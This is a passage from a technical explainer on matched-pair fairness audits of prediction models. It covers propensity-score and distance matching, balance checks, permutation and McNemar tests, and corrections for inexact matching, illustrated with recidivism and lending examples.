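If 60 out of every 100 defendants aged 25 with four arrests are Black, a defendant with that record has a propensity score of 0.6. Everyone with a score of 0.6 has a 60% chance of being Black, whatever their record, so knowing their age or arrests gives no further information about their race. The Black and white defendants with that score must therefore have the same mix of ages and arrests. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved this balancing property in 1983, and it is the method's main attraction.

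The property holds for groups but not for individual pairs. As with a risk score, very different people can score the same, such as a 22-year-old with two arrests and a 45-year-old with nine. If the share of men is the same in both racial groups at every age and arrest count, sex has no effect on the score, and a man may be paired with a woman even when sex strongly affects the prediction. These mismatches should balance out over many pairs, so the matched gap may still be sound. But individual fairness is based on comparing similar people, and the two people in a pair needn't be similar.

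Analysts often set the caliper on the logit of the score, log[e / (1 − e)], which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The difference between 0.98 and 0.99 is about eighteen times as large on this scale as the difference between 0.50 and 0.51. According to *Propensity Score and Instrumental Variable Techniques in Observational Transplantation Studies*, the usual limit is 0.2 standard deviations of the logit. Stuart reports that matching within this limit removes 98% of the bias in a normally distributed covariate when the logit's variance is twice as large in the treated group as in the control group. This suggests that the matched groups will be similar on average, but it doesn't establish that the members of each pair are alike.

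Medical practice is also little help in choosing covariates. Stuart advises against matching on anything the treatment may have affected. When race is the treatment, that could rule out most of what a court or lender records.

### Shortlisting by propensity score, then matching by distance

*Counterpart Fairness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) combines the two kinds of matching in a procedure called CFair. For each person in the protected group, which is usually smaller, CFair looks for a "counterpart" in the other group, meaning someone within a chosen distance δ. It drops people who have no counterpart.

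In the first stage, a model estimates everyone's propensity score from the covariates. For each Black person, the program shortlists the white people whose scores differ from that person's by less than a threshold. Wang and colleagues set this threshold at the 90th percentile of the differences across all possible pairs. About 90% of pairs therefore pass, and the first stage excludes only those whose scores differ most.

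The second stage compares the shortlisted people by a squared Mahalanobis distance, with a fitted weight matrix, W, in place of the inverse covariance matrix. W starts as an inverse covariance matrix, and the program adjusts it to reduce a total matching cost. The cost for each Black person is an average of the distances to the people on their shortlist, weighted towards closer candidates. For example, two candidates at distances of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the cost is 1.27. After fitting W, the program picks counterparts greedily.

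The flaw in this objective is that it can fall without anyone becoming more similar. Halving every entry in W halves both distances and lowers the objective to 0.69. A matrix of zeros makes everyone count as identical and lowers it to zero. The program starts from a sensible matrix and stops after at most 100 steps, so it may not reach zero, but its final weights depend partly on when it stops. Unlike distances that researchers fit to people's judgements, these weights also contain no information about which differences matter for the prediction.

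Wang and colleagues describe the pairs as one-to-one, but their definition only requires that each member of the protected group have a counterpart, so two Black people could share a white counterpart. Analysts who use the procedure should therefore state whether they allow this.

### What a small distance guarantees

Wang and colleagues also prove a link between the matched gap and the Dwork condition. If a model satisfies the condition with multiplier L, and no pair is more than δ apart, then:

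|matched gap| ≤ δL

The size of the average difference cannot exceed the average size of the differences, because positive and negative differences may cancel. The condition limits each difference to L times the distance within the pair, and no distance exceeds δ, so the size of the average difference is at most Lδ. A tighter limit is L times the average distance within pairs, which an analyst can calculate from the same data.

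In the six-person example, the prediction changes by 1 point per year of age (L = 1), so with a 10-year caliper the gap cannot exceed 10 points in either direction. The average age differences of 5.0 and 4.5 years lower the limits to 5.0 and 4.5 points. The observed gaps equal those limits, even though the model gives people of the same age the same prediction.

If the gap is above the limit, at least one pair violates the condition. Differences in opposite directions cancel, so a gap below the limit is very weak evidence that every pair satisfies it.

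The bound is of little use for yes-or-no decisions, because only a very large L satisfies the condition near the decision cutoff, and a limit above 100 percentage points doesn't rule out any gap. The bound also holds only if it uses the same distance as the condition. CFair limits the distance between propensity scores, but an individually fair model can still give very different predictions to a 22-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same propensity score. The theorem therefore doesn't limit CFair's matched gaps unless the analyst also limits how far apart matched people's covariates can be.

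### Checking the pairs

Before looking at predictions, the analyst should check whether matching made the groups more alike. The usual measure is the standardised difference, which is the difference between the groups' averages on a covariate divided by that covariate's standard deviation, before matching, in the group the search started from. In the six-person example, the average ages are 31 and 40.3, a standardised difference of 0.98. Searching from Black to white with reuse reduces it to 0.17. According to Stuart, regression adjustment becomes unreliable above 0.25.

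The remaining difference can still matter after the pairs pass that check, and the model in the example still shows a gap of −1.7 points. Stuart recommends using regression after matching to correct for this difference. In the example, correcting each pair by one point per year of age difference reduces every gap in the table to zero.

P-values are a poor way to check balance because they depend on sample size. An average age difference of two years, with a standard deviation of ten, is highly significant with 1,000 people in each group but far from significant with 50. An analyst could therefore seem to improve the balance by dropping people at random.

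Wang and colleagues tested CFair on intensive-care patients with sepsis. Ten of the 16 covariates they compared differed significantly between Black and white patients before matching, five after propensity matching alone, and none after both stages. Some of that improvement could reflect the smaller matched groups. The sizes of the differences are better evidence. Fourteen shrank after both stages, while those for blood glucose and systolic blood pressure grew slightly. But the researchers divided each difference by the covariate's average rather than its standard deviation, which makes some differences look trivial. For example, a one-degree difference in body temperature is less than 3% of the 37°C average.

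Balanced groups can still contain badly matched pairs. Suppose one pair consists of a Black defendant aged 20 and a white defendant aged 40, and another has the ages reversed. The average age in both groups is 30, but the two people in each pair are 20 years apart. A study should therefore report the distances within pairs, including the largest ones, preferably in familiar units such as years and arrests.

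When neighbours can be reused, readers also need to know how many distinct neighbours there are and how often the most reused ones appear. A thousand pairs that draw on only 40 white defendants contain far less information about white defendants than a thousand pairs that each use a different one. An unusual prediction for one of those 40 may affect dozens of pairs.

The share of people left unmatched, and who they are, is just as important. If a caliper removes most Black defendants with long records, the result applies mainly to those with short ones. Stuart suggests defining such exclusions by one or two covariates where possible, so that readers can tell whom the study covers. Researchers must also avoid counting unmatched people as evidence of fairness. In Zhao and Ng's method, a person with no neighbours is compared only with themselves and so gets a perfect score. Zhao and Ng report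 these cases separately. Such cases make up 0.3% of people in the COMPAS data but at least a quarter in WHAS, a small dataset on deaths after heart attacks.

Finally, the analyst can train a model to predict race from the covariates in the matched data. With equal numbers of Black and white people, guessing is right half the time, so much higher accuracy means that differences remain after matching. This test may reveal differences in combinations of covariates that don't show up in separate averages, such as young people with long records being mostly of one race. Raw accuracy can be misleading before matching. For example, a model that labels everyone in the intensive-care data white is right 90% of the time.

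The model has to predict race or sex on records it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues dropped two datasets, one on US incomes and one on German credit applicants, because a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, perfectly predicted race in the first and sex in the second. They concluded that the groups did not overlap. But a random forest can memorise its training records, and it would be remarkable if it could perfectly predict the sex of new applicants from details such as age, job and loan amount. In the COMPAS data, the random forest scored about 0.97 out of 1 at predicting race, while logistic regression, a simpler model that memorises less easily, scored 0.63. If memorisation explains the higher scores, the discarded datasets may have contained plenty of comparable people.

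## How does the randomisation test tell a real difference from chance?

The matched gap is almost never exactly zero, even when the model does not use race, because one member of a pair may be a year older or have one more arrest. The randomisation test compares the observed gap with the gaps that these chance differences alone would produce.

### The null hypothesis

The test starts from a null hypothesis, which is a precise statement of what "no difference" means. Here it is that, within each pair, the race label carries no information about which member got the higher prediction. If the two predictions in pair i are aᵢ apart, and dᵢ is the Black member's prediction minus the white member's, the null hypothesis is:

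Pr(dᵢ = aᵢ) = Pr(dᵢ = −aᵢ) = ½, independently for each pair

Under the null hypothesis, the two predictions in a pair can be far apart. Predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.70 are consistent with it, as long as the Black member was as likely to get the 0.30 as the 0.70.

The one-half comes from exchangeability, the condition that if the null hypothesis holds, either member of the pair was equally likely to carry either race label. A medical trial can guarantee this by assigning treatment with a coin toss. Race isn't assigned at random, so here exchangeability is an assumption, and it may fail if the two members still differ in other ways. *Prioritizing Variables for Observational Study Design using the Joint Variable Importance Plot* (2023) applies the same test to births by women who did or didn't take the diabetes drug glyburide, and calls it a "quasi-randomization test" because doctors had not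 assigned the drug at random.

### Swapping the labels

If the null hypothesis is true, swapping the two race labels in a pair produces a result that was just as likely as the real one. A swap leaves both predictions alone and only reverses the sign of the difference. The test therefore works as follows:

1. Keep the pairs and their predictions fixed, and calculate the matched gap.
2. Swap the labels within each pair with probability one half, deciding separately for each pair.
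3. Calculate the gap again.
4. Repeat for every possible combination of swaps, and count how often the gap is at least as extreme as the observed one. That share is the p-value.

Suppose there are five pairs, with differences of 0.10, 0.06, 0.08, −0.02 and 0.05. The Black member has the higher predicted risk in every pair but the fourth. The differences add up to 0.27, so the matched gap is 0.054. The sum and the average always rank the arrangements in the same order, so the analyst can work with the sum. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of swaps, and these give the five largest sums:

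| Pairs swapped | Differences afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.10, 0.06, 0.08, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.31 |
| None (the real data) | 0.10, 0.06, 0.08, −0.02, 0.05 | **0.27** |
| Fourth and fifth | 0.10, 0.06, 0.08, 0.02, −0.05 | 0.21 |
| Second and fourth | 0.10, −0.06, 0.08, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Fifth | 0.10, 0.06, 0.08, −0.02, −0.05 | 0.17 |

Only two of the 32 combinations have sums of 0.27 or higher, so the one-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A two-sided test also counts the two combinations with sums of −0.27 or lower, which gives 4/32, or 0.125. Neither is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The one-sided p-value is appropriate only if the analyst decided in advance to look for bias in one direction. If the analyst chose the direction after seeing the gap, the correct p-value is the two-sided one, which is twice as large.

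Five pairs could not have produced a significant two-sided result. If the Black member had the higher risk in all five, the two-sided p-value would still be 2/32, or 0.063. With six pairs it could fall to 2/64, or 0.031.

Instead of the average, the analyst could use the number of pairs in which the member of one race has the higher risk. That number is four out of five, and the one-sided p-value rises to 6/32, or 0.19, because the count ignores that the one exception is also the smallest difference. The swap test is valid for any statistic when the matches are exact. When they are only close, the analyst has good reason to use the average, because the proof in *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (2026) that the test remains valid in large samples covers only the difference in averages.

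### Thousands of pairs

A thousand pairs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of swaps, a number with 302 digits. The computer therefore tries a random selection. If it tries m random combinations, and b of them give a gap at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If 49 of 9,999 combinations are at least as extreme as the observed result, the p-value is 50/10,000, or 0.005. If none are, the p-value is 0.0001, not zero.

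Many analysts report b/m instead of (b + 1)/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why this is a mistake in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are one more random combination, so they belong in the count. Leaving them out produces too many false alarms. With 20 random combinations, b/m is 0.05 or less in 2 out of 21 datasets with no real difference, a false alarm rate of 9.5% instead of 5%. With 1,000 combinations the rate is 5.1%, which hardly matters for a single test.

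P-values of zero are a bigger problem when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random rearrangements for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can change a zero. An auditor who tests several models at several thresholds, separately for men and women, faces the same problem on a smaller scale. With ten tests, the usual correction counts a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. The auditor then needs at least 200 random combinations per test, since the lowest p-value that 99 combinations can give is 0.01.

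Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's argument and filled it. The formula is valid if the permitted rearrangements form a group, which means that doing nothing is permitted, a permitted rearrangement can undo each one, and carrying out any two in succession amounts to a permitted rearrangement. Within-pair swaps meet these conditions, but a rule that always swaps exactly half of the pairs doesn't. Suppose there are four pairs, each with a difference of 0.10 in the same direction. The full test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/16. But swapping exactly two pairs always gives a sum of zero, so the p-value for the real sum of 0.40 would keep falling as the computer drew more rearrangements.

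### Yes-or-no predictions

When the model only predicts whether someone will reoffend, the difference within a pair is 1 if it predicts reoffending for the Black member alone, −1 if it does so for the white member alone, and 0 if both get the same prediction. Swapping the race labels reverses the sign of the difference, so it affects only discordant pairs, in which the two members get different predictions.

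The whole test therefore reduces to coin tossing. If there are n discordant pairs and the null hypothesis is true, the number in which the Black member gets the prediction of reoffending has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses. This is the McNemar test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. With k as the smaller of the two counts, the exact two-sided p-value is:

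exact p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. If the two counts are equal, the p-value is 1.

Suppose 12 pairs are discordant, and the white member gets the prediction of reoffending in 3 of them and the Black member in 9. Twelve coins can fall in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways, and 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 of these give 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2 × 299/4,096, or about 0.146.

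A variant called the mid-p value counts only half the probability of the split that actually occurred:

mid-p = exact p − C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

In the example this subtracts 220/4,096, or 0.054, and leaves a mid-p value of about 0.092. (The subtraction is of the full term because the exact p-value has already doubled everything.)

The adjustment is needed because the exact test is too conservative when there are few discordant pairs. With 12 discordant pairs, a split of 2 to 10 has an exact p-value of 0.039 and a split of 3 to 9 has one of 0.146, and no value between them is possible. An analyst who uses a 5% standard will therefore raise a false alarm only 3.9% of the time. With ten discordant pairs the figure is 2.1%, and with eight it is 0.8%. This lower false-alarm rate comes with a greater chance of missing real differences.

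*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated how often the exact and mid-p tests raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios of 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, while the mid-p test's averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 4.95%. The exact test needed 49 pairs on average to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points, and the mid-p test needed 43. Fagerland and colleagues recommend never using the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for evaluating clinical AI models, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

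The mid-p test's false alarm rate can exceed 5%. With eight discordant pairs, a split of 1 to 7 has a mid-p value of 0.039, so the analyst would call it significant, but eight fair coins would split at least that unevenly 7.0% of the time. Fagerland and colleagues report lower rates because they average over all the possible numbers of discordant pairs. The mid-p test is still reasonable for most purposes, and with thousands of discordant pairs, the two versions give practically the same answer.

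The formula is easy to get wrong. Joshi defines k as the number of discordant pairs of one particular kind, but it should be the smaller of the two counts. In the 12-pair example, entering 9 instead of 3 gives an impossible p-value of 1.91. Joshi also used mid-p for a race-flip test, in which changing the race entry altered a logistic regression model's predictions for 41 Black people, 27 in one direction and 14 in the other. The published p-value is 0.0516, just short of significance, but the formula gives 0.044. Subtracting only half of the last term reproduces the published value. It also reproduces the figure of 0.78 for a split of 13 to 15, which should be 0.71.

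### The same test as a comparison of rates

As with scores, the matched gap for yes-or-no predictions equals the difference between the two groups' averages, which here are the rates at which the model predicts reoffending. Pairs where both members get that prediction count towards both rates and cancel when we subtract:

(both + Black only) − (both + white only) = Black only − white only

In one set of 10,949 matched pairs from Joshi's tables, for example, the logistic regression model predicted 1 for 8,141 people on one side of the pairs and 7,905 on the other, a difference of 236. The discordant pairs split 2,403 to 2,167, which is also a difference of 236, or 2.2% of all the pairs.

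A McNemar test on matched pairs checks for statistical parity, meaning equal rates, within the matched sample. The matching determines whose rates are compared, and each person counts once for every pair they appear in.

The pairing also affects the p-value, sometimes in a perverse way. Here are two hypothetical models, each tested on 1,000 pairs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both predicted to reoffend | 330 | 130 |
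| Only the Black member | 70 | 270 |
| Only the white member | 30 | 230 |
| Neither | 570 | 370 |
| Rate among Black members | 40% | 40% |
| Rate among white members | 36% | 36% |
| McNemar p-value | below 0.0001 | 0.07 |

The gap is 4 percentage points for both models. Model A gives similar people different predictions in 100 pairs and Model B does so in 500, so Model B is much further from individual fairness. But only Model A fails the test, because a surplus of 40 is large for 100 coin tosses and unremarkable for 500. An analyst should report the number of these discordant pairs and the gap alongside the p-value.

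### What a small p-value rejects

A small p-value does not prove that the average gap differs from zero. The null hypothesis requires more than a zero average gap, so it can be false even when the average gap is zero.

Suppose a model gives the Black member a risk 0.01 higher in nine pairs out of ten and 0.09 lower in the tenth. The average gap is zero, but the race label carries plenty of information because the Black member usually has the higher risk. If an analyst draws only ten pairs, there is a 35% chance that the Black member's risk will be 0.01 higher in all of them. The two-sided p-value is then 2/1,024, and the analyst will probably conclude, wrongly, that the model gives Black people higher risks on average. With a thousand pairs, the sample almost always includes some of the rare large differences, and the test wrongly finds an average difference only around 5% of the time.

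DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, warn of a related mistake in tests that shuffle labels across the whole dataset. They distinguish a strong null hypothesis, that two groups have identical distributions, from a weak one, that only some summary such as the average is equal. A shuffle tests the strong hypothesis, so it can reject it because one group's scores are more spread out, even when the averages are equal. For example, if the scores of 100 Black applicants have a standard deviation of 0.3 and those of 900 white applicants have one of 0.1, with the same average, then by their formulas a plain shuffle would report a significant difference in averages in about 36% of such datasets. They propose dividing the difference by an estimate of its standard error before shuffling. Within-pair swaps largely avoid this problem in big samples,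 because they estimate chance variation from the differences within pairs.

Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, works out how much the distinction matters for the McNemar test. Wilson's example is about treatments, but it carries over to race if we assume that race was assigned within each pair as if by a coin toss. Out of 1,000 pairs, the model predicts reoffending for both members in 100, neither in 800, only the Black member in 70 and only the white member in 30. The ordinary one-sided p-value is about 0.00004, which is strong evidence against the claim that race made no difference to anybody's prediction.

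A critic could make the weaker claim that race raised some Black people's predictions and lowered others', with no net effect. To reject this, the analyst has to reject every pattern of effects that would make it true. In the hardest pattern to reject, race caused the Black member's prediction of reoffending in all 100 pairs where both members got one, and prevented one for the Black member in 100 of the 800 pairs where neither did. Without those effects, 300 pairs would have been discordant, split 170 to 130. The p-value for that split is 0.012, about 300 times larger than before but still significant. The best estimate is that race added a net 40 predictions of reoffending among the Black members, and Wilson's method gives a 90% range of 12 to 66.

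### Differences that the test misses

The McNemar test counts only discordant pairs. Twelve of them split 3 to 9 therefore give the same p-value whether they come from 20 pairs or 20,000, although the matched gap is 30 percentage points in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The test can also miss large differences in score, because it leaves out pairs with the same prediction. If the model predicts reoffending for anyone with a risk above 0.50, a pair with risks of 0.51 and 0.99 is left out, while a pair with 0.49 and 0.51 is counted. An analyst who has the scores should test them too.

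Testing the scores still misses differences that cancel out across pairs. If one model gives the Black member a risk exactly 0.01 higher in each of 20 pairs, the two-sided p-value is about 0.000002. If a second model gives the Black member a risk 0.40 higher in ten pairs and 0.40 lower in the other ten, the p-value is 1. Most people would rather be judged by the first model, because it treats similar people almost identically.

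If a model is too harsh on young Black defendants and too lenient on older ones, the two biases can cancel out in the overall test, but separate tests by age group may reveal both. The analyst should choose the groups in advance, because with ten independent tests at the 5% standard, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant by luck.

The randomisation test does not work with the average absolute difference, which measures how far apart the predictions are regardless of who got the higher one. Swapping labels changes only the signs of the differences, so in the five-pair example the average absolute difference is 0.062 in all 32 combinations. Every combination is therefore "at least as extreme" as the real data, and the p-value is 1 whatever the model does. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for similar measures of spread. To judge whether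 0.062 is too large, the analyst needs a different comparison, such as the differences in prediction between equally similar people of the same race.

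## When does a small p-value show that race made the difference?

A small p-value from the randomisation test means that the race labels line up with the predictions more closely than chance would explain. Race may still not be the reason, because the members of a pair usually also differ in age, record and other ways, and those differences may be correlated with race.

### Splitting the gap in two

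Let f(x, r) be the model's prediction for someone with covariates x and race entry r. For a person i of race a and a neighbour j of race b:

f(xᵢ, a) − f(xⱼ, b) = [f(xᵢ, a) − f(xᵢ, b)] + [f(xᵢ, b) − f(xⱼ, b)]

The first bracket is the direct term, the change in one person's prediction when only the race entry changes. A race-flip test measures this term. The second bracket is the covariate term, the difference that remains between the two people when both have the same race entry. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.48 for a Black defendant and 0.40 for the white neighbour, and changing the Black defendant's race entry to white lowers the prediction to 0.45. The direct term is then 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03, and the covariate term is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05.

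The split between the direct and covariate terms depends on whose race entry the analyst changes. If the white neighbour's predicted risk rises from 0.40 to 0.42 when the entry changes to Black, the direct term is 0.02 and the covariate term is 0.06. Changing the Black person's entry instead gives a different split whenever the race entry affects some people's predictions more than others'.

The matched gap over all pairs splits into the same two terms, which can have opposite signs. One of Joshi's models used linear discriminant analysis, which classifies people by a weighted sum of the entries in their records, including race. In 14,801 pairs of a Black person and a white neighbour, it predicted reoffending for only the Black person in 3,723 and only the white person in 3,366, a gap of 2.4 percentage points against Black people. But changing the race entry from Black to white added a prediction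 of reoffending for 354 of the Black people and removed none. The direct term is therefore −2.4 points, so the covariate term must be +4.8 points. The model's direct use of race favoured Black people, and the gap against them came from other differences between them and their neighbours.

Anyone who can run the model can calculate the direct term for every record without matching or p-values, but outsiders often can't run a commercial score. *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* (2019) therefore treats race like a medical treatment and considers the COMPAS prediction each defendant would have received with a different race. Only one of the two predictions can be observed, so the paper estimates the effect of race by comparing matched people. "With a different race" could mean with a different race entry, which is all the direct term covers, or with a different life, including different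 treatment by the police.

### Models that ignore race

If a model does not use race as an input, the direct term is zero. If the pairs also match exactly on every input, the model receives the same record twice and gives the same prediction, so the gap is zero too. A gap in a race-blind model can therefore come only from imperfect matching or from inputs that the analyst left out of the matching.

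Imperfect matching can easily produce a very small p-value. Suppose a race-blind model lowers the predicted risk by one percentage point for each year of age, and the Black members of 1,000 pairs are on average six months younger than their neighbours. Their predicted risk will be half a point higher on average. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 4 points, this gap is about four standard errors from zero and the p-value is below 0.0001, even though the gap comes entirely from the difference in age.

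Left-out inputs are more interesting because one of them may be a proxy, a characteristic that brings information about race into the predictions. Suppose an analyst matches loan applicants on income and savings, but the lender's model also uses postcode. If the model favours postcodes where mostly white applicants live, the resulting gap in predictions between matched applicants of different races is evidence that postcode is acting as a proxy. But years in the current job, which many people would consider fair for a lender to use, could produce the same gap, and the p-value would not show whether the input responsible was a proxy or a legitimate one.

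An analyst who can run the model can at least separate the effect of left-out inputs from that of imperfect matching by building a hybrid record. Suppose the model predicts a 0.70 chance of repaying for the white applicant and 0.62 for the Black applicant. The hybrid record has the white applicant's income and savings but the Black applicant's postcode, and the model predicts 0.63 for it. Postcode then accounts for 0.07 of the 0.08 gap, and the small difference in finances accounts for the other 0.01.

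### Uneven odds within pairs

The swap test relies on exchangeability, which in turn depends on how similar the two members of a pair are. In *Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs*, Pimentel and Huang (2023) give the probability that applies when they differ. Applied to race, it is:

Pr(i is the Black member) = oᵢ / (oᵢ + oⱼ), where o = e / (1 − e)

Here e is a person's propensity score for being Black, and o is that score expressed as odds. If the two people in a pair have scores of 0.6 and 0.5, their odds are 1.5 and 1, so the person with the higher score has a 60% chance of being the Black member. The same difference in scores matters more near 0 or 1. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the odds are 9 and 4, and the chance is 69%.

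Uneven odds don't bias the test if they are unrelated to the predictions, because the errors cancel across pairs. In criminal records, the two will often be related. If Black defendants have more recorded arrests on average, an extra arrest raises both the propensity score and the predicted risk. The member with the higher prediction will then be Black more than half the time, even if the model ignores race.

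In a large study, a slight tilt is enough. Several of Joshi's tests had about 7,000 discordant pairs. Suppose the odds within pairs are 53 to 47 instead of even, which is what propensity scores of 0.53 and 0.50 would produce. The expected split is 3,710 to 3,290. Under the null hypothesis the count should be 3,500, with a standard deviation of √(7,000 × ¼), or about 42, so:

z = (3,710 − 3,500) / 42 ≈ 5

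Fair coin flips would produce a split this uneven about once in two million attempts. With 70 discordant pairs, the same proportions would give a z of only 0.5, which is not statistically significant.

### How close do the matches have to be?

A bigger dataset also contains closer neighbours, but Guo and Rothenhäusler (2022) show in *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies* that the tilt often doesn't disappear fast enough as the data grow. They studied pairs chosen without reuse to minimise the total Mahalanobis distance, and found two obstacles.

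One cause of false alarms is a shortage of partners. If 60 of every 100 people with a certain record are Black, at least 20 of those 60 must take a partner with a different record, however large the dataset. Guo and Rothenhäusler prove that in a simple model with one covariate that affects the outcome, the false alarm rate approaches 100% as the sample grows if the group that needs partners is the majority in any range of that covariate. Having more white people overall doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, the comparison group is nearly twice as large as the group that needs partners, but some people have propensity scores above one-half and the test fails in the same way.

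The other obstacle is that the bias from imperfect matching can shrink too slowly as the sample grows. When the sample quadruples, the chance variation in the matched gap halves, so the bias has to fall by more than half to become negligible by comparison. In simulations with four covariates and no propensity score above 0.475, the bias fell slightly too slowly, and the false alarm rate appeared to rise as the sample grew from 200 to 2,000. The researchers ran a standard check of covariate balance on every simulated dataset, and it never detected a problem.

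*When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* gives conditions under which the ordinary swap test remains valid in large samples. The data must have no more than three continuous covariates, and every propensity score must be below one-half by a margin. The matching must minimise the total squared distance without reusing anyone, and the average outcome must change smoothly with the covariates.

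The limit of three comes from comparing two rates. With n people and d covariates, chance variation shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), while the bias can shrink as slowly as n^(−2/d). If the sample becomes 16 times larger, chance variation falls to 25% of its original size. The bias falls to about 16% with three covariates, 25% with four and 40% with six. The article's simulations show the same pattern. There was no average effect to find, so a test at the 5% standard should have rejected the null hypothesis in about 5% of datasets:

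| Continuous covariates | 500 people | 2,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 14.5% | 21.5% | 28.7% |

Covariates with only a few categories cause less trouble because an analyst can match them exactly. But an audit of a risk score could easily involve more than three covariates with many possible values, such as age, arrests, convictions and time served. Joshi's data also violate the condition on propensity scores when the search starts from Black people. Because 57% of the people are Black, some scores must exceed one-half.

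These proofs also assume that outcomes vary among people with identical covariates, as the health of similar patients does. A race-blind model's predictions violate this assumption if the analyst matches on every input, because the covariates then determine the prediction. As the pairs get closer, the differences that the swap test uses to judge chance variation shrink along with the bias. A rough calculation puts chance variation at n^(−1/2 − 1/d), so the bias can shrink as slowly as chance variation with only two covariates. The guarantee for three covariates is therefore unreliable in this case.

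Guo and Rothenhäusler recommend regression after matching. The analyst regresses the predictions on race and the covariates in the matched sample, then tests the coefficient for race with standard errors that allow for unequal variance. They prove that if all propensity scores are below one-half, the resulting p-value remains valid in large samples even when the true relationship is slightly curved. Testing the coefficient by swapping race labels instead understates the chance variation when some propensity scores exceed one-half, because the real labels remain correlated with the covariates after matching but the swapped labels do not.

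### Swapping with a weighted coin

Pimentel and Huang keep the swap test but replace the fair coin with probabilities based on propensity scores. The analyst estimates everyone's propensity score, calculates the probability of each labelling within each pair, and draws the labels with those probabilities. When the two people in every pair have equal scores, this is the ordinary test.

In the earlier example with five pairs, the Black member had the higher predicted risk in all but one, and the one-sided p-value was 2/32, or 0.0625. Suppose the propensity scores imply a 60% chance that the higher-risk member of each pair was Black. The observed arrangement then has a probability of 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 0.052, and the only more extreme one has a probability of 0.6⁵, or 0.078. The p-value is the sum of the two, so it about doubles, to 0.13.

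The correction depends on how accurately the scores are estimated. Pimentel and Huang prove that the false alarm rate exceeds the chosen standard by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the labels, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. They also prove that this excess vanishes in large samples if a logistic regression describes the scores correctly, but the proof requires estimating the scores from a separate and much larger sample, which few matched studies have. In their simulations, estimating the scores from the matched study's own data made only a minor difference.

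Weighting can correct the size of the gap as well as the p-value. *Randomization-Based Inference for Average Treatment Effects in Inexactly Matched Observational Studies* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that, for pairs, divides each difference by twice the probability of the labelling that occurred. Suppose a race-blind model gives two people risks of 0.50 and 0.40, and the one with the higher risk has a 60% chance of being the Black member of the pair. The unweighted difference is +0.10 with probability 0.6 and −0.10 with probability 0.4, so it averages +0.02 even though the model ignores race. After weighting, the difference is 0.10/1.2 = +0.083 or −0.10/0.8 = −0.125, and the average is zero. The method also avoids the weighted swap test's assumption that race either has no effect or affects everyone equally.

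Neither method adjusts for anything missing from the propensity model. If the analyst leaves out postcode, a gap that arises from postcode remains, which is the right result for an analyst looking for proxies for race.

### If the labels changed, the pairs would too

The weighted test still holds the pairs fixed while it swaps labels. That is correct in a medical trial, because the researchers form the pairs before assigning treatment. But in a matched-neighbour test, the analyst uses the race labels to form the pairs, so different labels could have produced different pairs.

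If two Black defendants are aged 20 and 25 and two white defendants are aged 30 and 35, matching with the smallest total squared distance pairs 20 with 30 and 25 with 35. Swapping the race labels in the second pair makes the Black defendants 20 and 35 and the white defendants 30 and 25, and the same rule then pairs 20 with 25 and 35 with 30. This swap does not belong in the comparison, because an analyst who had started with those labels would never have tested the original pairs. Of the four labellings possible by swapping within pairs, only two produce the original pairs: the real one and the one with both pairs swapped. If the Black member has the higher risk in both pairs, the one-sided p-value is therefore 1/2, not 1/4.

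In *Re-evaluating the impact of hormone replacement therapy on heart disease*, Pimentel and Yu (2024) give an example with four treated people, six possible partners and no treatment effect. The ordinary swap test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625, and the weighted coin raises it to 0.11. Only 3 of the 16 labellings would have produced the same pairs, and restricting the test to those three gives a p-value of about 0.41.

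They developed a fast way to find the permitted labellings when the matching uses a single score. On observational data about hormone replacement therapy, their test gave much less evidence of an effect on heart disease in the general population than the usual tests do, which is closer to the results of randomised trials. However, their test has less power, and with only three permitted labellings, as in the small example, no result could be significant.

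*Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs* (Li, 2024) instead keeps the labels and covariates fixed and swaps the outcomes within each pair. Swapping outcomes can't change the pairs, because the matching didn't use them. The two arrangements of a pair's outcomes have probabilities of 1/(1 + R) and R/(1 + R), where R is 1 if the match is exact and the two people have no relevant hidden differences. This reasoning requires that people with those covariates could have had either outcome. It doesn't help with a race-blind model if the analyst has matched on all its inputs, because each person's covariates then determine the prediction.

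### Shared neighbours

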